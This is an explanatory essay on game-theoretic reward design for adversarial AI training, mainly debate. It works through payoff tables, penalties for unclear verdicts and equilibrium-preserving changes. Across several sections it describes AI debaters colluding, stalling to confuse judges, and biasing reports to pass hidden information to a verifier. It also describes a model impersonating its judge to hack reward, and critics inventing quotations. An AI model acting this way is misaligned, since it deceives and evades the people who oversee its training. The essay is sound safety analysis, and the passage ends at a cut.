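# How small changes to reward rules can reverse behaviour in adversarial training games

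## Training games, payoffs and what counts as a reversal

In a training game, two or more learning systems receive rewards according to how they do against each other. Developers use such games when they cannot easily write down the right answer to a task, but they or a judge can tell who did better. A reward rule turns the outcome of each round into a number for every player, and the training algorithm adjusts each system towards whatever earned it more. The designer chooses the rule to encourage some behaviour, such as pointing out an opponent's errors, but the algorithm uses only the numbers. If a small change to the rule makes pointing out errors earn less than keeping quiet, training will tend to produce players that keep quiet, regardless of why the rule was changed.

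Elementary game theory can often determine whether a change will have this effect before training begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. The designer of a training game, whose intentions matter most, is not one of the players.

### The debate game

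The standard example in AI safety comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer (they may give the same one). They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. In the paper's running example, about where to go on holiday, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and did not need to, because each debater had a reason to find facts that hurt the other's case.

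That reason comes from the reward, which is zero-sum. One player's gain always equals the other's loss, so Alice benefits as much from a flaw in Bob's argument as from a strength in her own. The designers don't have to define honesty and reward it directly. The proposal depends on an empirical claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that two well-trained debaters will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

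Their evidence was suggestive, and they presented it that way. In their theoretical analysis, they replaced the human with a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computations. Such a judge can handle the class of problems known as NP by checking a single answer, and with optimal debate it can handle PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be far larger. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and each had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players were search procedures with full access to the judge, and the experimenters had assigned one of them to be honest. The result is therefore evidence about whether honesty wins under strong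 play, but not about whether training would find honest play. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the proposal, warns that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a debate protocol as the rules of the exchange plus the rewards, and *AI safety via debate* (2018) already considers changing only the rewards. One change is to reward both debaters when both are honest. This makes the game nonzero-sum, and because the designer has no independent definition of honesty to check against, the debaters could collude on false statements that sound consistent. A second change keeps the game zero-sum but replaces win-or-lose rewards with graded ones. Under a win-or-lose rule, a debater who is behind has reason to gamble, possibly on a misleading argument, much as a losing Go player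 starts a large fight. The judge could instead give Alice a score *a* between −1 and 1 and give Bob −*a*. Suppose Alice is certain to lose by 0.2 if she argues honestly, while a misleading argument would win by 0.1 with probability 0.3 and lose by 0.9 otherwise. Under win-or-lose rewards she should mislead, since only that gives her a chance of winning, but under graded scores she should argue honestly, since misleading earns her −0.6 on average.

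Debate training now exists at a realistic scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them, with a weaker model as judge. The solution's writer receives *r*, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on held-out problems, against 72.6% for a model trained against the judge with no critic, and it held that peak for much longer. By default, the researchers prompted the critic to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and attacking only material flaws. In another version, they prompted it to argue against the solution as strongly as possible. After training, critics under both prompts were adversarial and nitpicked a good deal, so the reward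 had overridden the "Honest Broker" instruction.

Other training games follow the same general plan. In an attacker and defender game, one model writes prompts to draw unsafe replies from a second model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) gives the two models exactly opposed rewards, while *MAGIC* (2026) gives each its own reward and lets the defender move second. In a task-writer and solver game, the writer sets problems for the solver, and the writer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common rule that gives higher rewards for harder tasks if the solver sometimes succeeds, and *Absolute Zero* (2025) gives the highest rewards for tasks of moderate difficulty. In a generator and discriminator game, the basis of generative adversarial networks, one network produces images and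 the other tries to tell them from real ones.

### One table

A much simplified debate, invented here to illustrate the arithmetic, helps define the remaining terms. Alice gives either a sound answer or a flawed one that looks more attractive at first. Bob either challenges the answer or lets it pass. The judge always rules correctly on a challenge, but mistakes the flawed answer for a sound one if Bob lets it pass. In each cell, the first number is Alice's payoff, the amount the reward rule gives her for that outcome, and the second is Bob's.

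| | Bob challenges | Bob lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's answer is sound** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice's answer is flawed** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If Alice's answer is flawed, Bob's best response is to challenge it, which earns him +1 instead of −1. If Bob always challenges, Alice's best response is a sound answer. But if her answers are always sound, Bob's best response is to let them pass, and if he lets everything pass, hers is a flawed answer. In every cell, then, one player would do better by switching strategy.

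A Nash equilibrium (here just "equilibrium") is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. The game in this table has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with set probabilities. If Alice gives a sound answer two times in three, Bob expects −1/3 whether he challenges or lets the answer pass. If Bob challenges one time in three, Alice expects +1/3 from either kind of answer. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so these two strategies form an equilibrium. Language models can play mixed strategies in practice because they usually sample their outputs at random, so a model could well challenge a third of the answers it sees.

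Formal guarantees about training games often concern equilibrium, and they can depend on a single payoff. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* proves that, at equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. The proof assumes that a bare refusal earns exactly zero, so the defender can always secure at least that much by refusing. If a designer found the model too timid and deducted a little for refusals, the defender would lose that option and the proof would no longer hold. Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that says it must, and they describe a cycle that could prevent it, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies because they have none to practise on, and then whichever starts lying again wins for a while.

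### Margin and reversal

Suppose the intended behaviour is for Bob to challenge flawed answers. Its margin is how much more reward Bob gets from it than from his best alternative, with the opponent's strategy held fixed. Bob gets +1 for challenging a flawed answer and −1 for letting it pass, so the margin is 2.

Suppose the designer finds that Bob challenges too many sound answers and charges him a fee for every challenge. With a fee of 1, the margin against a flawed answer falls to 1, so Bob still does better by challenging. With a fee of 3, he gets −2 for exposing the flaw and −1 for ignoring it, so the margin is −1. This is a reversal, meaning a change of reward rule that turns the margin of the intended behaviour from positive to negative. The fee was supposed to make Bob challenge more carefully, but it has made even correct challenges irrational. A symmetric penalty, which takes the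 same amount from both debaters when a debate ends unclearly, can do similar damage less obviously.

A reversal is easy to confuse with a weaker failure, in which the incentive to challenge merely disappears. This happens when the fee is exactly 2, which makes the margin zero. Training then pushes Bob neither towards challenging flawed answers nor away from it, so he may keep challenging as before, or his behaviour may drift. If a designer sees challenges slowly becoming rarer, this may be the reason, and a small bonus for successful challenges could fix it. After a reversal, Bob loses by challenging, so a bonus has to outweigh that loss before it gives him a reason to challenge again.

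In the other kind of failure, the margin stays positive and the intended behaviour is still rewarded, but so is something unwanted. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which one debater reports, round by round, the probability of each next step in a long computation. The opponent can dispute a report, but the verifier rules against it only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance. Many different reports within that tolerance win equally well, so a debater with a hidden second aim can bias its reports slightly to pass the verifier information about some unrelated matter. The amount of information passed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the verdict stays correct throughout. This is a mathematical result about a model of debate, and nobody has yet shown trained debaters doing it, but a designer who checked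 only whether accurate reporting is still rewarded would miss the problem. The paper proposes keeping the incentive for accuracy and adding a consistency check over several rounds, which narrows the room for persistent bias.

### Goodhart's law and the second player

People who see a reward rule backfire usually reach for Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, make this more exact. In their terms a regulator has a goal and can act only on a proxy for it, and a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the two. They distinguish four variants:

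- regressional, where selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise;
- extremal, where optimisation reaches a region in which the old relationship no longer holds;
- causal, where the regulator's own intervention breaks the link;
- adversarial, where another agent with different goals breaks it.

The adversarial variant covers two situations. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has its own aims and acts knowing that the regulator will select on the proxy. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

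Ordinary Goodhart effects are common in training games. When Kenton and colleagues trained their model with no critic, it learned to insert text impersonating the judge, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this pattern, in which a model improves on the proxy while getting worse at what developers wanted, as a direct instance of Goodhart's law. Adding a critic did not eliminate the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length.

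A reversal is like a cobra effect because the regulator's own incentive produces the harm. But the cobra breeders exploited a bad measure, whereas in the table above the judge never errs when Bob challenges, and the fee of 3 still stops him from challenging. The problem is the size of the reward for a correct challenge, so a better judge would not help.

The fee also changes Alice's behaviour, and this is what is special about a game. Before the fee, one in three of her answers was flawed. With a fee of 3, Bob does best to let everything pass, and her best response is to give a flawed answer every time. The designer did not change Alice's rewards, so someone who inspected those four numbers might conclude that her incentives were intact. In a sense they are, but Bob now behaves differently.

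Even a fee too small to cause a reversal can change the opponent's behaviour. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as something that, like the weather, does not respond strategically. He showed that when a game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, changing one player's payoffs changes the opponent's equilibrium strategy but not the player's own. The table gives an example. With a fee of 1, the margin for challenging a flawed answer is still positive and Bob still challenges one time in three at equilibrium, but the share of Alice's answers that are flawed rises from one third to two thirds.

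A designer has to start with both players' payoffs, before and after the change, for every outcome that matters. The next step is to identify the type of change, since some are harmless. For example, Kenton's two rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this does not affect the equilibria, because subtracting half a point from each player in every outcome leaves all best responses the same. If the change is not of a harmless type, the designer solves for the equilibrium under both rules and then varies the size of the change, since fees of 1, 2 and 3 had three different effects on the same table. It makes sense to choose a repair only after these steps. Finally, the designer trains players under the repaired rule and tests how much either could still gain by switching strategy, which is known as exploitability.

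## Writing out the payoffs when both debaters are penalised for an unclear result

In the simplified debate between Alice and Bob, every round ended in a verdict. Real judges are sometimes left confused, and the designer then has to decide what each debater gets. In 2020 Vojtěch Kovařík, who had already worked on the theory of AI debate, argued that penalising both debaters would very likely break debate as a safety method, even though it looks fair and ought to discourage confusing arguments. His full argument appears in Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay that defends a different departure from zero-sum rewards.

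Kovařík accepts that penalising both sides would probably make discussions between people more productive, but he worries about debaters that care only about their reward. Suppose a debater notices a flaw in the opponent's proposal that is fatal but hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge results in a draw, but Kovařík says that doing so becomes counterproductive if both debaters lose instead.

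### Two readings of the example

The example gives probabilities but no payoffs, so the payoffs here are assumptions. Let the payoff be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and −*c* for each debater if the result is unclear. An ordinary draw is then *c* = 0, and "both have lost" is *c* = 1. Suppose also that the debaters have even chances if nobody mentions the flaw. Silence then has an average payoff of 0, so the margin for criticism equals the average payoff from criticising.

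The payoff from criticism depends on what "5%" means. On a conditional reading, the 5 points apply only when the judge is not confused. The critic then wins 55% of the 90% of debates in which the judge is clear. That is 49.5% of all debates, with 40.5% lost and 10% unclear. On a net reading, the 5 points are what remains after allowing for confusion, so the critic wins 55% of all debates, with 35% lost and 10% unclear.

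| | Wins | Loses | Unclear | Average payoff | Stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Silence** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | |
| **Criticism, conditional reading** | 49.5% | 40.5% | 10% | 0.09 − 0.10*c* | *c* = 0.9 |
| **Criticism, net reading** | 55% | 35% | 10% | 0.20 − 0.10*c* | *c* = 2 |

Whether Kovařík's conclusion is right depends on the reading. At *c* = 1, an unclear debate is penalised as much as a defeat, so a debater's payoff depends only on its overall chance of winning. On the conditional reading, criticism lowers that chance from 50% to 49.5% and earns −0.01, so he is right and the penalty has caused a reversal. On the net reading, criticism raises it to 55% by definition and earns +0.10, so the debater should still criticise and he is wrong.

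The conditional reading is the charitable one because it makes his example work, but only by a margin of −0.01. The payoff of a single debate varies by about 1 in either direction, so detecting that margin from results alone would take tens of thousands of debates. A designer running a short trial would probably not notice the reversal. Training would also push the debaters towards silence only slowly, unless the penalty were larger; at *c* = 2, the margin is −0.11.

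A designer can also introduce this penalty by accident. Many reward rules give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Doubling these payoffs and subtracting 1 converts them to the scale used here without changing best responses. Giving neither debater a reward for an unclear debate is then the same as *c* = 1, and splitting the point is the same as *c* = 0. In the comments on Demski's essay, Rohin Shah mentions in passing that a judge could answer "I don't know", in which case either nobody gets a reward or the debaters split it. On the conditional reading of Kovařík's example, a debater should keep quiet under the first rule and criticise under the second.

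*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recommends letting critics agree with the answer they are reviewing, and letting judges conclude that neither participant has supported its case. This matters most for code, where a mistaken account of what a program does can persuade a judge that doesn't run it. The advice seems sensible, but anyone who follows it in training faces the same choice about what the debaters get when the judge rejects both. Kenton and colleagues' vote-share rule treated an even split as a draw. They sampled the judge eight times, so a four-to-four split gave each debater half a point.

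### When both debaters can criticise

Suppose now that both debaters have a decision to make, because each has found a hard-to-explain flaw in the other's proposal. Use the conditional reading and assume each criticism has an independent 10% chance of confusing the judge. If both debaters criticise, the judge is not confused in 81% of debates (0.9 × 0.9). In those debates the two 5-point advantages cancel out, so each debater has an even chance of winning. Both are penalised in the other 19%.

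| | Bob criticises | Bob stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice criticises** | −0.19*c*, −0.19*c* | 0.09 − 0.10*c*, −0.09 − 0.10*c* |
| **Alice stays silent** | −0.09 − 0.10*c*, 0.09 − 0.10*c* | 0, 0 |

If Bob is silent, Alice's margin for criticising is 0.09 − 0.10*c*, as before. If Bob criticises, it is 0.09 − 0.09*c*. The penalty term is slightly smaller in that case because Bob's criticism already has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Alice's criticism adds 10% of the remaining 90%, or 9 percentage points.

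These two margins change sign at different penalties:

- Below *c* = 0.9 both are positive. Criticism is dominant, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does.
- Between 0.9 and 1, Alice should criticise if Bob does and stay silent if he does. Both debaters criticising is an equilibrium, and so is both staying silent.
- Above 1 both margins are negative and silence is dominant.

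In the middle range, the outcome of training could depend on how often the debaters criticise at the start. With *c* = 0.95, for example, Alice does better by criticising only if Bob criticises more than about 53% of the time. Debaters that begin above that rate would push each other towards criticism, and those that begin below it towards silence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. An equilibrium of mutual criticism is therefore not enough if there is another in which both flawed proposals go unchallenged.

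Kovařík's case, *c* = 1, is the boundary. If Bob always criticises, Alice does equally well by criticising or staying silent. If he is silent even occasionally, she does better by staying silent. Mutual criticism is still formally an equilibrium, but neither debater has an incentive to keep criticising.

He also worried more generally that any departure from fully opposed rewards would make criticism lower the debaters' combined reward. In the table, this happens with every positive penalty. The two payoffs add up to 0 if both debaters are silent, −0.20*c* if one criticises and −0.38*c* if both do. With *c* = 0.5, each debater still does best by criticising, but both then get −0.095 instead of the 0 they would get if both stayed silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so debaters that meet repeatedly might learn not to criticise each other.

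Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already described this danger as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". One of their examples was a negative reward for inconclusive debates. In the later argument, the debaters don't even need an agreement when *c* is above 1, because each does best to keep quiet whether or not it expects the other to attack.

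### Why a losing debater wants confusion

The designer presumably penalised unclear debates because some debaters make a debate unclear on purpose. Kovařík and Carey study the incentive to do this in a toy model they call feature debate, which is simple enough to solve.

In a feature debate, the world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function of those features, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know the whole list. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, *N* features each. The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on what the debaters reveal, but stops after seeing 2*N* features. A debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and that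 estimate. This makes the game zero-sum. If Alice says 1, Bob says 0 and the judge ends at 0.8, then Alice gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and Bob gets −0.6. The judge can also check any feature, so the paper assumes debaters never lie about a feature's value.

If the question depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the debate reaches the true answer. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as possible in the worst case. Kovařík and Carey build three kinds of question to show how this happens, and two of them directly concern unclear results.

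One dishonest strategy is to stall. The example starts with a question whose true answer is 1 and adds a pair of features, a "problem" and a "fix". If the problem feature equals exactly 1 and the fix does not, the answer becomes 0. The judge initially gives this possibility no weight, because a feature is so unlikely to equal exactly 1. Both features actually equal 1, so the true answer is still 1. But when the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. A question can contain many such pairs. If the honest debater has five turns and needs four to make its case, it has time to answer one distraction but not two. In a stronger version, a single problem takes several turns to explain away. The dishonest debater never lies, so a rule against false statements would not prevent the stalling.

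The other kind of question keeps the judge uncertain to the end. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether an odd number of the first *K* features equal 1. The judge's estimate stays at one half until all *K* are revealed. If *K* is larger than *N*, neither debater can reveal them all alone, so either can keep the judge at one half by withholding features. Both debaters then do best by answering "one half", which is always wrong. If the judge instead expects most features to be 0 but they are all 1, the estimate swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 with each new feature, and the judge sides with whoever spoke last.

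(The third kind is simply unfair. To prove that *K* features all equal 1, the honest debater must reveal every one of them, while the other debater only has to avoid helping.)

Kovařík and Carey draw a practical test from the model. If swapping the debaters' speaking order greatly changes their payoffs, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. In the swinging example, the advantage of speaking last can be as large as the whole range of possible answers.

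The judge in a feature debate always finishes with an estimate, so the model can't be used directly to work out what the payoffs for an unclear verdict should be. It does show that a debater with the wrong answer can gain by wasting time or withholding information, even when the rewards are zero-sum. According to the paper, losing debaters may also complicate a debate on purpose to make its outcome more random.

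### Deterring stalling without silencing critics

A debater who is sure to lose expects −1. If it has a tactic that confuses the judge with probability *s*, and an unclear result gives it −*c* instead, then using the tactic has an expected payoff of −(1 − *s*) − *sc*, or −1 + *s*(1 − *c*). This beats −1 whenever *c* is below 1, however small *s* is. The designer therefore needs a penalty of at least 1 to remove the incentive to stall, and a penalty above 1 to make stalling lower the debater's expected payoff.

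But in Kovařík's example, on the conditional reading, criticism stops being the dominant strategy when the penalty reaches 0.9, and silence is dominant when it exceeds 1. So no penalty stops stalling without also silencing critics. Between 0.9 and 1, losing debaters still gain by stalling, and honest critics may already have stopped criticising.

A smaller penalty still reduces stalling somewhat. A debater with a chance *v* of winning expects 2*v* − 1 from a clear verdict, so it prefers confusion only if *v* is below (1 − *c*)/2. When an unclear result is an ordinary draw, every debater who is behind prefers confusion. At *c* = 0.5, only those with less than a 25% chance of winning do, and at *c* = 0.8, only those with less than 10%, while criticism still has a margin of 0.01. A designer might accept this, but the debaters who still stall are those with the weakest cases, and a clear verdict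 would have been most useful in their debates.

The conflict comes from the numbers in the example, so it is worth having the general formula. Let *q* be the chance that a criticism confuses the judge, and let *w*′ be the critic's chance of winning if it does not. From even starting chances, criticism earns

(1 − *q*)(2*w*′ − 1) − *qc*

and silence earns 0. Criticism therefore pays as long as *c* is below

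*c*\* = (1 − *q*)(2*w*′ − 1)/*q*.

With *q* = 10% and *w*′ = 55%, the threshold is again 0.9. With *q* = 2% and the same *w*′, it is 0.98 × 0.10/0.02 = 4.9. Any penalty between 1 and 4.9 then does what the designer wanted, since it makes stalling a losing move and leaves criticism worthwhile. At *c* = 2, the critic's margin is 0.058. The same range works when both debaters can criticise, because the threshold against an opponent who criticises is slightly higher, at 5.

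A useful penalty exists whenever *c*\* is above 1, which is equivalent to (1 − *q*)*w*′ > 1/2. This means that criticism must raise the debater's overall chance of winning, with unclear debates counted as not won. The net reading of Kovařík's example satisfies the condition, and penalties between 1 and 2 work there. On the conditional reading, with *w*′ = 55%, the condition holds only if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%, so it fails at the 10% Kovařík chose.

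Assuming that the debaters start with even chances is also a special case, and it makes the symmetric penalty look better than it is. Suppose a silent debater would win with probability *v*, and that criticism raises that probability by 5 percentage points when the judge stays clear but confuses the judge 10% of the time. The debater will then criticise only if the penalty is below 1.9 − 2*v*. This threshold is 1.3 for a debater with a 30% chance of winning, 0.5 for one with a 70% chance, and 0.1 for one with a 90% chance. It falls because a debater in a stronger position loses more when the judge becomes confused. If debate works as hoped, the debater in the stronger position is usually the honest one, so as a symmetric penalty rises, the honest debater tends to stop criticising first.

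A designer who wants to set *c* therefore has to estimate *q* and *w*′ for sound criticisms, especially those that are hard to explain. Experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that *w*′ may not be high. They trained a critic to persuade a frozen judge of the true verdict, using the correct answers to set its reward. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its task. Recognising a wrong solution is evidently easier than convincing the judge that it is wrong. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic easily swayed it with unsound criticism, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the other player of misreading the question. Estimates that combine sound and unsound criticism could therefore make a penalty look safe for honest critics when it is not.

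The designer could also penalise only one debater, as Kenton and colleagues did with a word limit. A critic that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, while its opponent lost nothing. A critic that stayed within the limit was not penalised, even if the judge ended up undecided. This works because it is easy to see who wrote too much but often hard to see who confused the judge. However, the researchers admit that limits of up to 150 words can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. A separate outcome for unclear debates may not help anyway, since their preliminary runs that permitted draws performed about as well as training with no critic, or worse.

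Kovařík and Carey also mention letting the judge ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate. Their framework treats the answer the judge adopts and the rewards the debaters receive as separate choices, so a designer can discard the answer from an unclear debate and still score the debate as a draw. That protects anyone who would have relied on the answer and leaves critics willing to speak, but a losing debater can still gain by stalling. They also suggest holding a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, but warn that it could be harder to judge than the original question.

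### Demski's case for rewards that are not zero-sum

Demski agrees with Kovařík that an extra penalty for unclear debates can discourage honest criticism, but he rejects the broader conclusion that rewards must be zero-sum. He worries that a losing debater will keep arguing. If the judge gives a single verdict at the end, that debater has an incentive to attack the honest side's arguments for as long as it can, hoping to have the last word.

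He proposes scoring each turn instead and adding up the scores. One side makes a proposal, and the two sides then alternate until the debate stops at random or nobody has more to say. After each turn, the judge assesses the new contribution, assuming nobody will refute it. If it seems to refute the previous argument decisively, the speaker gets +1 and the opponent gets −2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns 0.

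In Demski's example, a person has found $100 and asks two AIs what to do with it. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that forbids pets, and recommends bringing donuts to work instead. The second AI gains 1 point for this and the first loses 2. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, so it gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second AI concedes, and both finish on −1.

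The larger loss is meant to make conceding worthwhile. Suppose the debate ends after any given turn with probability *p*, and that if it continues, the opponent always refutes a lie. Under a +1/−1 rule, a convincing lie gains 1 immediately and loses 1 with probability 1 − *p*. It earns *p* on average, which is more than the 0 from conceding, because the debate might end before the opponent replies. Under the +1/−2 rule, the lie earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. This is negative when *p* is below one half, meaning the debate is more likely than not to continue after each turn. In that case, a debater with nothing honest left to say should concede.

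Demski thinks his rule would also let a designer who had some independent way of detecting lies punish them freely, because both debaters are supposed to be honest. In ordinary debate, one side often has to defend the worse answer, so punishing lies would put that side at a severe disadvantage.

The same arithmetic applies to honest statements, where it brings back Kovařík's problem. Let *r* be the chance that the opponent finds a convincing reply, honest or not, if the debate continues. Counting only the statement and that reply, a statement earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*)*r* under the +1/−2 rule. If *p* is 10%, a debater should keep quiet whenever *r* is above about 56%. Under the +1/−1 rule, the statement earns at least *p* whatever *r* is, so debaters have no reason to hold back anything convincing, whether true or false. The extra point of penalty deters every statement that is likely to attract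 a convincing reply, so it helps only if lies attract such replies much more often than honest criticisms do. Demski says that, roughly, lying must be more than twice as hard as telling the truth, and he notes that some lies are much easier than others.

He raises several of the objections himself. His argument assumes that people can always understand an explanation of why an argument or refutation is bad. But every argument, good or bad, may have some false refutation that convinces the judge at first. In that case honesty is still an equilibrium, since an honest opponent concedes to an honest argument, but it may be one of many. The game then resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, except that the players take turns and can leave at any time. A debater who doubts the opponent's honesty may reasonably resign at once to avoid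 losing 2 points repeatedly.

Debaters also resign early in the honest equilibrium, because honest debaters have nothing to object to. A developer watching debates end after one turn could not tell whether the debaters had reached that equilibrium. The debaters would also get little practice at refuting dishonest objections.

Shah's objections in the comments were more damaging. He pointed out that a dishonest debater doesn't win a zero-sum debate just by continuing to argue. If some honest arguments have no convincing false reply, and the debate is long enough to reach them, the honest side gets the last word. The +1/−2 rule could do worse in the situation it was meant for. The first debater opens with a lie, and the second concedes rather than risk losing 2 points if its honest refutation meets a convincing false reply. And if every argument has a convincing counterargument, nothing in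 the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule that relies on the judge can make honesty the only equilibrium.

Demski largely conceded the point, adding a note to the essay that he had not given much of an argument for preferring rewards that are not zero-sum. He wrote that the benefit he had claimed depended on odd assumptions under which debate looks doomed anyway. He kept a weaker idea, that convincing lies may always exist but be harder to find than honest replies, so training might settle on honest play before the debaters learn to lie well. He thought it would be hard to gain confidence in this. This idea also doesn't support the +1/−2 rule, because if lies are hard to find, a dishonest debater will run out of them under any scoring rule. He still thought a losing debater who keeps arguing might be a problem, but probably not one his scoring rule could help with.

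## Sorting reward changes that preserve best responses from those that do not

Without solving the game, a designer can show that many reward changes preserve best responses. For each outcome, the designer subtracts a player's old payoff from the new one, then compares these differences across the player's own actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. If, for each opponent action, the differences are all equal, the payoff gaps between the player's actions have not changed. If this holds for both players, the old and new rules have the same best responses and therefore the same equilibria.

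The test works because a best response depends only on comparisons between a player's own actions. Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the payoff when the player does *a* and the opponent does *b*. The player prefers *a* to *a*′ when *u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*) is positive. If the designer adds a term *h*(*b*), which depends only on the opponent's action, it cancels in the subtraction. If the designer multiplies all of a player's payoffs by a positive constant, the size of each difference changes but its sign stays the same. Both changes therefore preserve the player's best responses, including when the opponent plays a mixed strategy and the player averages these differences over *b*.

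In the simplified debate between Alice and Bob, suppose the designer adds 1 to Bob's payoff whenever Alice's answer is flawed, because those rounds are harder for him. Challenging a flawed answer now earns him +2 and letting it pass earns 0, so he still gains 2 by challenging. A penalty for challenging fails the test, because it lowers his payoff for one action and not the other.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, call two games strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs differ only by a term that depends on the opponent's action. They credit Morris and Ui (2004) with showing that such games have the same equilibria. But the equilibrium payoffs can differ, and so can a player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In one of their examples, the only equilibrium gives each player 29,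 but neither can guarantee more than 28. Adding −1, +1 or +1 to a player's payoff, depending on which of three actions the opponent takes, raises the guarantee to 29 and leaves the equilibrium unchanged. A designer who tracks average reward, or relies on a proof that a player can always secure some minimum, therefore has to recalculate these values even after a change that preserves the equilibria.

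A change that fails the test may still be harmless. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) proved that, among transformations that act on payoffs player by player and strategy by strategy, only positive affine ones, which multiply by a positive constant and add a term, preserve best responses in every game. Any other such transformation changes best responses in some game, but perhaps not in the designer's. For example, fining both players for a draw at rock-paper-scissors fails the test, because a player can affect the chance of a draw. It is still an equilibrium for both players to choose each action with probability one third, since every action draws equally often against such an opponent.

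### The zero-sum part and the common-interest part

Any two-player game is the sum of a zero-sum game and a common-interest game, in which both players always get the same payoff. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves that this split is unique. The common-interest part is half the sum of the two payoffs, and the zero-sum part is half the difference. If Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 1, the common-interest part is 3 for both, and the zero-sum part is +2 for Alice and −2 for Bob.

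Splitting a game into zero-sum and common-interest parts makes some reward changes easier to understand. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting, although both would gain if they both cooperated. If the designer instead rewards each player with the sum of both payoffs, the zero-sum part disappears and the common-interest part doubles. Mutual cooperation then replaces mutual defection as the only equilibrium. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) accepts that this may be good engineering but argues that designers should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve it.

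A symmetric penalty lowers both players' payoffs by the same amount. It therefore changes only the common-interest part of the game, which is half the sum of the payoffs, and leaves the zero-sum part, which is half their difference, unchanged. A designer can introduce such a penalty without noticing. *Decompositions of two player games* (2011) makes a similar split for rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. If a win is worth 2 and a loss is worth −1, the zero-sum part is the ordinary game with stakes of 1.5, and the common-interest part gives each player 0.5 unless they draw. Apart from a constant, this is the same as fining each player 0.5 for a draw.

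If neither player can affect when a penalty falls due, it takes the same average amount whatever they do, so it is harmless. If a player can affect it, the designer has to compare the extra cost it puts on the intended behaviour with the margin. Let *m* be the margin before the change and *p* the size of the penalty. Suppose the penalty falls due with probability *q*₁ under the intended behaviour and *q*₂ under the best alternative. The new margin is

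*m* − *p*(*q*₁ − *q*₂).

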